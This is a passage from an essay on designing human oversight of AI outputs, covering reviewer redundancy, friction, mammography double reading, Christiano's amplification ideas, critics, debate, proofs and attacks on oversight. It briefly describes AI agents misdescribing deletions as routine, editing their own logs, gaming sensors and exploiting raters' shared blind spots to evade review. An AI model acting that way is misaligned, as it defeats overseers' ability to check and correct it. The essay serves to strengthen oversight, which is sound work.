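Showing all of the AI's work is sometimes better than withholding part of it. In another experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, people relied less on incorrect answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. Splitting a data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit also helped them verify the result. These displays make checking easier, which fits the finding that explanations help when verification takes little effort.

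Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is well suited to catching perturbations that fool only the machine. An insurance employee who has already written "dented door" will notice when the AI reports an undamaged car. If the picture also misleads the employee, deciding first won't prevent the mistake.

### Choosing where to add friction

Decide-first procedures are one kind of deliberate friction, which makes an action slower or harder so that people think before acting. Conklin and colleagues, who designed the alert system for submarine technicians, draw on a 2026 catalogue of cognitive vulnerabilities by Gupta and colleagues. An entry pairs a feature of an AI system with a human limitation and describes the failure that results. It also gives a remedy, a way to measure whether the remedy works, a check on who bears the burden, and a way for the organization to inspect the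 process.

In Conklin and colleagues' own entry, a submarine technician receives a flood of alerts while their workload changes with the submarine's surroundings. The technician may start to ignore the display or approve whatever it recommends. As a remedy, the system would choose among four levels of review. The AI could handle an alert and log it, ask the technician to check the riskiest step, ask for a full review of its reasoning, or refer the case to specialists ashore. Measures of success include the number of faults caught for a given amount of reviewing capacity and the number missed. The burden check tests whether the system puts technicians with less capacity at a disadvantage.

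The design also includes periodic forced review, in which the technician must examine a sample of cases that the AI would otherwise handle alone. This keeps the technician in practice and discourages blind trust. Conklin and colleagues have not tested this design.

Forced review is better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. With a 5% sample, a single harmful action has a 95% chance of going unreviewed. If the same kind of harmful action occurs 20 times, the sample has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one, though the technician still has to recognize it.

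Too much friction defeats its purpose. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that the forcing functions that most reduce over-reliance are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that excessive prompts and warnings can cause alert fatigue. Hospitals already have this problem. Conklin and colleagues cite figures of up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care, and an invalid rate of 85 to 99.4% for clinical alarms.

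*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) would require friction in high-stakes judgments and prohibit it for simple information searches and for emergencies where delay could be fatal. Dykstra suggests sorting actions by their consequences. An agent could carry out minor or easily reversed actions alone, while others would need approval beforehand or take effect only for a limited time. People would set these categories in advance, so the agent could not decide which of its actions needed review.

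Sorting actions this way also saves time. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each careful check takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes 100 minutes. If ten of those requests are irreversible, checking only those takes five minutes. The software must identify them from what each command would do rather than from the agent's description, because an agent trained on approval could learn to describe a permanent deletion as routine cleanup.

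## Combining reviewers, measurements and AI assistance

A company that has sorted out which AI actions need careful review might assign three people to each of them. If each person misses 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Most of this benefit disappears if the reviewers have half of their misses in common. Then 10% of faults get past everyone. Each reviewer also misses one in nine of the remaining faults, which brings their individual miss rate back to 20%. All three now miss:

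0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or 10.1%

| Reviewers | Missed by all, independent misses | Missed by all, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

When reviewers tend to miss the same flawed outputs, adding a second reviewer helps a great deal, but adding a third hardly helps. Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs and a single flag blocks an output, three independent reviewers will block about 14% of sound outputs.

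Optimization makes shared misses more common among the faults that get through. In the example with shared misses, a second reviewer would miss 56% of the faults that the first had missed. But a fourth reviewer would miss 99% of the faults that the first three had all missed, because nearly all of those faults exploit a weakness that everyone has. Training a system on many people's ratings filters errors in a similar way. An output that exploits one rater's quirk will score badly with the next rater, so training consistently rewards only errors that raters share. Elsayed and colleagues used the same principle when they designed perturbations on ten networks at once.

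A company therefore gains more from a few reviewers who can see or know different things than from a larger number of similar ones. In the robot-hand case, one rater with a side view would have helped more than ten watching through the same camera.

### Double reading in mammography

Many breast cancer screening programmes, including Germany's, require two radiologists to interpret each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. A consensus conference or an arbitrator may then settle the case, which limits the false alarms that a second reader adds.

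Double reading still leaves many cancers undetected. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 69.9 to 71.7% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Some of the remaining cancers may have been invisible or not yet present when the women were screened, so they were not necessarily all errors shared by both readers.

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors find after a negative screening and before the next appointment. Researchers can estimate how many were visible at screening by looking at the mammograms again. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 cases from a Swiss programme, and radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used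 three-dimensional mammograms, radiologists classified 17% of 46 interval cancers as clear misses and another 22% as showing subtle but significant signs. These reviews probably overstate what a reader could have found at the time, because a faint sign is easier to see when the reader knows that a cancer followed.

AI software misses some, but not all, of the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the newer version of one program gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. However, a high score does not prove that the software found the cancer. In the study of three-dimensional mammograms, the software marked the correct site in 16 of the 46 interval cancers and the wrong site in 11.

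The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether such software improves screening in practice. It randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to a procedure in which software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with access to the software's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, the AI-supported procedure found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

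Later results were stronger. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, but most of the additional ones were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The number of interval cancers, a more direct measure of misses, was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, improved significantly.

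MASAI cannot show how much of the gain came from the software making different mistakes from the radiologists, because the trial also changed how many people read each mammogram and what they knew about it. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram is high-risk may search it more carefully, which would counteract the tendency to miss rare targets.

The ScreenTrustCAD study isolated the software's contribution better. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software acted as a third reader that could send a case to the consensus conference on its own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this triple reading as superior to the conventional procedure, so the software must have caught some cancers that both radiologists had missed.

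These results probably overstate how well the same combination would handle optimized faults, because tumours do not adapt to avoid detection. An attacker who knows that a radiologist and a program both check each scan can search for an alteration that fools both. Fooling both is harder than fooling the program alone, but robust surrogate networks make it easier.

### Random failures and inputs that fool every copy

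In 2016, Paul Christiano distinguished two problems that call for different kinds of redundancy. Reliability amplification means combining agents that occasionally fail at random into a group that fails less often. Security amplification means making a group harder to fool than its members when some inputs make every member fail. He gave the example of showing ten copies of himself the same misleading argument, which would mislead all of them.

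For reliability amplification, Christiano proposed sampling three agents, letting them discuss the problem and propose actions, and having them vote. Suppose each agent fails independently with probability ε = 1%. The chance that at least two fail is:

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

In about 3% of cases, exactly one agent fails, and the result depends on whether the other two recognize its proposal as bad. If the group picked a proposal at random in these cases, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would return to about 1%. The vote therefore helps only if the other agents can tell good proposals from bad ones. Christiano also noted that the vote can fail if the failing agent is much more capable than the others, since it could propose something whose flaws they cannot see.

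The talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a related method for combining AI models. Its guarantees hold even if an adversary controls some of the models, as long as most are good. The system may decline to answer, and how often it does depends on how much the good models' outputs overlap. The speaker leaves open how to obtain good models. If most of the models shared a blind spot, they would not count as good on the questions it affected.

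For security amplification, Christiano suggested meta-execution, in which many agents work on a question and none of them sees all of it. Each agent receives a short message with references to other messages, and it can look up a reference, ask another agent a question or return an answer. For example, an agent checking an argument might see only "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" It could ask others about x, a and b without reading them. This might protect the agents from an argument that would persuade anyone who read it in full.

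The plan depends on the parts being too simple to contain an attack. Christiano imagined a person generating questions at random by various methods, and defined the complexity of a question Q from the probability µ(Q) that this process would produce it:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Half the time, the process picks a random question and then one of the N parts that agents would split it into. A part's probability is therefore at least the total probability of the questions that contain it, divided by 2N. A question about when something happened could come from thousands of larger questions, so it is more probable, and thus simpler, than any of them. With 16 parts, each part has to leave out about 5 bits about the original question, because 2 × 16 = 2⁵. If splitting continues until every part is simpler than the simplest attack on one person, no part can fool anyone.

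Christiano thought researchers could test whether simple questions are safe. One person spending 30 seconds on each question could check about 200,000 a year. Going by intuition rather than measurement, Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

He later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution could not work on its own. Several objections suggest why. Some skills are lost when people see only fragments. A translator who never sees a whole sentence translates it worse, and if the task is split finely enough, the group might know only to consult a dictionary. A critic who won a prize from Christiano argued that the group could remain vulnerable even if every member were safe. Simple operations can combine to carry out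 any computation, so an attacker might write an input that makes the group run the attacker's program while each member performs only a small, innocent step. Limiting what members see could also make it harder for them to notice such an attack.

Reviewers of AI outputs would face the same trade-off. Someone who sees a contract one clause at a time is less exposed to a persuasive overall story but cannot notice that clause 4 contradicts clause 19, or that a clause is missing. Christiano also cautioned that security amplification would not directly protect an overseer from the agent being trained. A rater whose approval shapes an AI system is in that overseer's position.

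### AI critics and debaters

An AI critic flags possible problems in another system's output for the reviewer. A reviewer who reads "line 214 deletes the customer table" has to check one line instead of searching 300. In earlier experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's output easy to check.

How much an AI critic adds to human review depends on which mistakes it shares with people. Networks and people often disagree about optimized images, but the image generators that Fukiage tested were insensitive to some of the lighting errors that people overlook. Critics trained on human text and ratings may also learn human mistakes.

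Suppose a reviewer and a critic each miss 20 of 100 faults, including 10 that both miss because of the same weakness. Together they would miss about 11, as in the earlier table. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a fifth of the faults that only the critic caught, they would miss about 13. The critic will also raise false alarms. If the 100 faults are spread among 10,000 outputs and the critic objects to 5% of the sound ones, it will make 80 valid criticisms and 495 mistaken ones. A reviewer who finds that only one criticism in seven is right may soon stop checking them.

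Running several copies of the same critic would remove some random errors, but the copies would all miss the same kinds of problems. A critic based on a different model, or one that can run the code rather than just read it, is more likely to catch problems that the copies miss.

Debate is a related method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder and says that a backup exists. Its opponent replies that the backup is empty and names the backup directory, which the judge can open to check. Proponents hope that an honest debater can always lead the judge to some small point where a false claim is easy to check.

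Debate may fail if the disagreement cannot be narrowed to a point that the judge can check. The judge then has to pick the side that sounds better, and training debaters to win would reward persuasive writing. The explanations that Fan and colleagues tested show that persuasive writing could mislead a judge. However, their participants and the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues saw only one side, so neither experiment tested debate.

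Debate also cannot expose a fault that neither debater notices. A demanding test would use wrong answers that earlier judges had approved, since these are most likely to exploit a weakness that judges share. Researchers could compare judges who work alone with judges who see one critique and judges who see a debate. If debate helped with ordinary wrong answers but not with these, it would offer little protection against a system trained on approval.

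Using a critic in training also changes what it can be relied on to catch. If a system is rewarded only when both the reviewer and the critic approve, training favours outputs that get past both. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, raise the separate concern that attackers may target AI tools used to simplify oversight.

### Tests, sensors and proofs

Some checks do not depend on how an output looks. A pressure sensor in a robot's fingers can register contact with a ball regardless of the camera angle. Software can verify a backup by restoring the files and comparing them with the originals, so a forged screenshot would make no difference. In mammography, an undetected cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, so screening programmes can count interval cancers and estimate how many both readers missed.

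A measurement is only a proxy for the result people want. A robot trained to activate a pressure sensor might press the ball against the table instead of lifting it. Similarly, a wrong program can pass all its tests, as some did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Developers can make this harder by generating new tests after the system has submitted its program.

A formal proof covers every case within its assumptions, not just the ones that somebody thought to test. For a payment program with input x and output f(x), a tester might check ten values, whereas a proof could establish:

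for every valid x, f(x) ≤ the approved limit

A proof checker's result does not depend on how convincing the code looks, but people still have to decide what to prove. A program could obey a payment limit and still send the money to the wrong account. People then review a much shorter statement of what the code must do, instead of the code itself. The statement is easier to read carefully, but anything reviewers overlook in it would affect everything that relies on it.

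Measurements also need protection from the system they measure. If an AI agent can edit the log that records its actions, the log is no more reliable than the agent's own report. A company should therefore collect the log, run the tests and store the results on computers that the agent cannot change.

### Evaluators kept out of training

Many qualities, such as whether advice is sensible, can't be checked with a sensor or a proof. For these, a company can reserve some evaluators whose judgments never influence training. If the training raters become steadily more satisfied while the held-out evaluators do not, the system has probably learned to exploit something peculiar to the training raters or to the reward model.

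Held-out evaluators can miss the same faults as the raters whose judgments are used in training. In the example at the start of this section, a new reviewer would approve 99% of the faults that had got past three others. Training never used the new reviewer's judgments, but it exploited a weakness that this reviewer shares with the raters. Held-out evaluators should therefore have advantages over the raters, such as an hour instead of three minutes, the original documents, another camera angle or the ability to run the program.

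Developers can also optimize against held-out evaluators by accident when they use the scores to choose between versions of a system. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best-scoring version will appear about 3.7 points better than average. Choosing the highest score also favours any version that happens to exploit the evaluators' blind spot. One solution is to keep a final group of evaluators who judge only the chosen version, and to replace them once their scores have influenced a decision.

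### Attacks on the oversight process

An attacker who can log in as a reviewer does not need to deceive one. Ditz and colleagues, some of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, analysed human oversight as if it were a computer application. They mapped how information flows between the AI system, its users, the overseers and management, and looked for six standard types of threat.

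| Threat | Example | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker steals an overseer's password, or an AI agent obtains it through a poorly secured tool | Overseers' control over actions taken in their name |
| Tampering | Someone poisons the training data or hides instructions in a message | Overseers' understanding of the AI system |
| Repudiation | A bribed overseer performs a forbidden operation and alters the log | Honest intentions and reliable records |
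| Information disclosure | An eavesdropper intercepts data sent to the overseers | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Attackers flood the overseers' network with traffic | The ability to monitor or stop the system |
| Elevation of privilege | A manipulated AI system gains enough rights to overrule an intervention | The power to intervene |

Ditz and colleagues recommend software that detects intrusions, encryption, protection against floods of network traffic, and openness about the system's components and training data. They also recommend training overseers to resist phishing, threats and bribery, and hiring a red team, an independent group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses. They call these measures a minimum and leave to future research the question of how well they work for human oversight.

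Most of these measures would not stop a faulty output that looks right. It arrives through the normal channel from an authorized system, so encryption protects it like any other message and an intrusion detector would find nothing unusual. Red teaming could help if the team attacked the reviewers' judgment as well as the software. For example, the team could optimize faulty outputs to fool a few reviewers, then count how many also get past colleagues who had not seen them. This would measure how many faults the reviewers miss in common.

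### Organizing several layers of oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework for deciding who should oversee what. They separate the AI system's task from the work of overseeing it, and divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report about one patient. In systemic oversight, developers look for patterns across many cases and may retrain the system. In compliance oversight, an official enforces legal and contractual duties.

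The systemic layer is the natural place to look for shared misses. If both readers miss a tumour, nothing about that case alerts them, but someone who tracks yearly totals could notice an unusually high number of interval cancers.

The framework treats monitoring as a signal detection problem, the same approach behind the measures of sensitivity and reluctance in the attention experiments. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. They also ask whether overseers have the authority and skill to intervene, and whether intervening is practical at that moment. These questions help to identify where oversight failed. The robot's raters lacked information about depth, whereas radiologists who looked straight at a gorilla without reporting it had the information but did not notice the gorilla.

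The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two officially appointed overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. This can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer even when the two reviewers' misses are independent. If each misses 45% of faults because they rely on the other, about 20% of faults will get past both, the same share as with one careful reviewer who misses 20%.

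The four cases tested whether people could use the template and whether it revealed problems, not whether it reduced errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that appointing overseers can create an illusion of control and that productivity targets may reward them for accepting AI outputs quickly. They also point out that standard evaluation methods may be inadequate to determine whether human oversight meets legal requirements. A company could start by planting the same faults before and after it reorganizes its reviewers, and separately counting the faults that one person misses and those that everyone misses.
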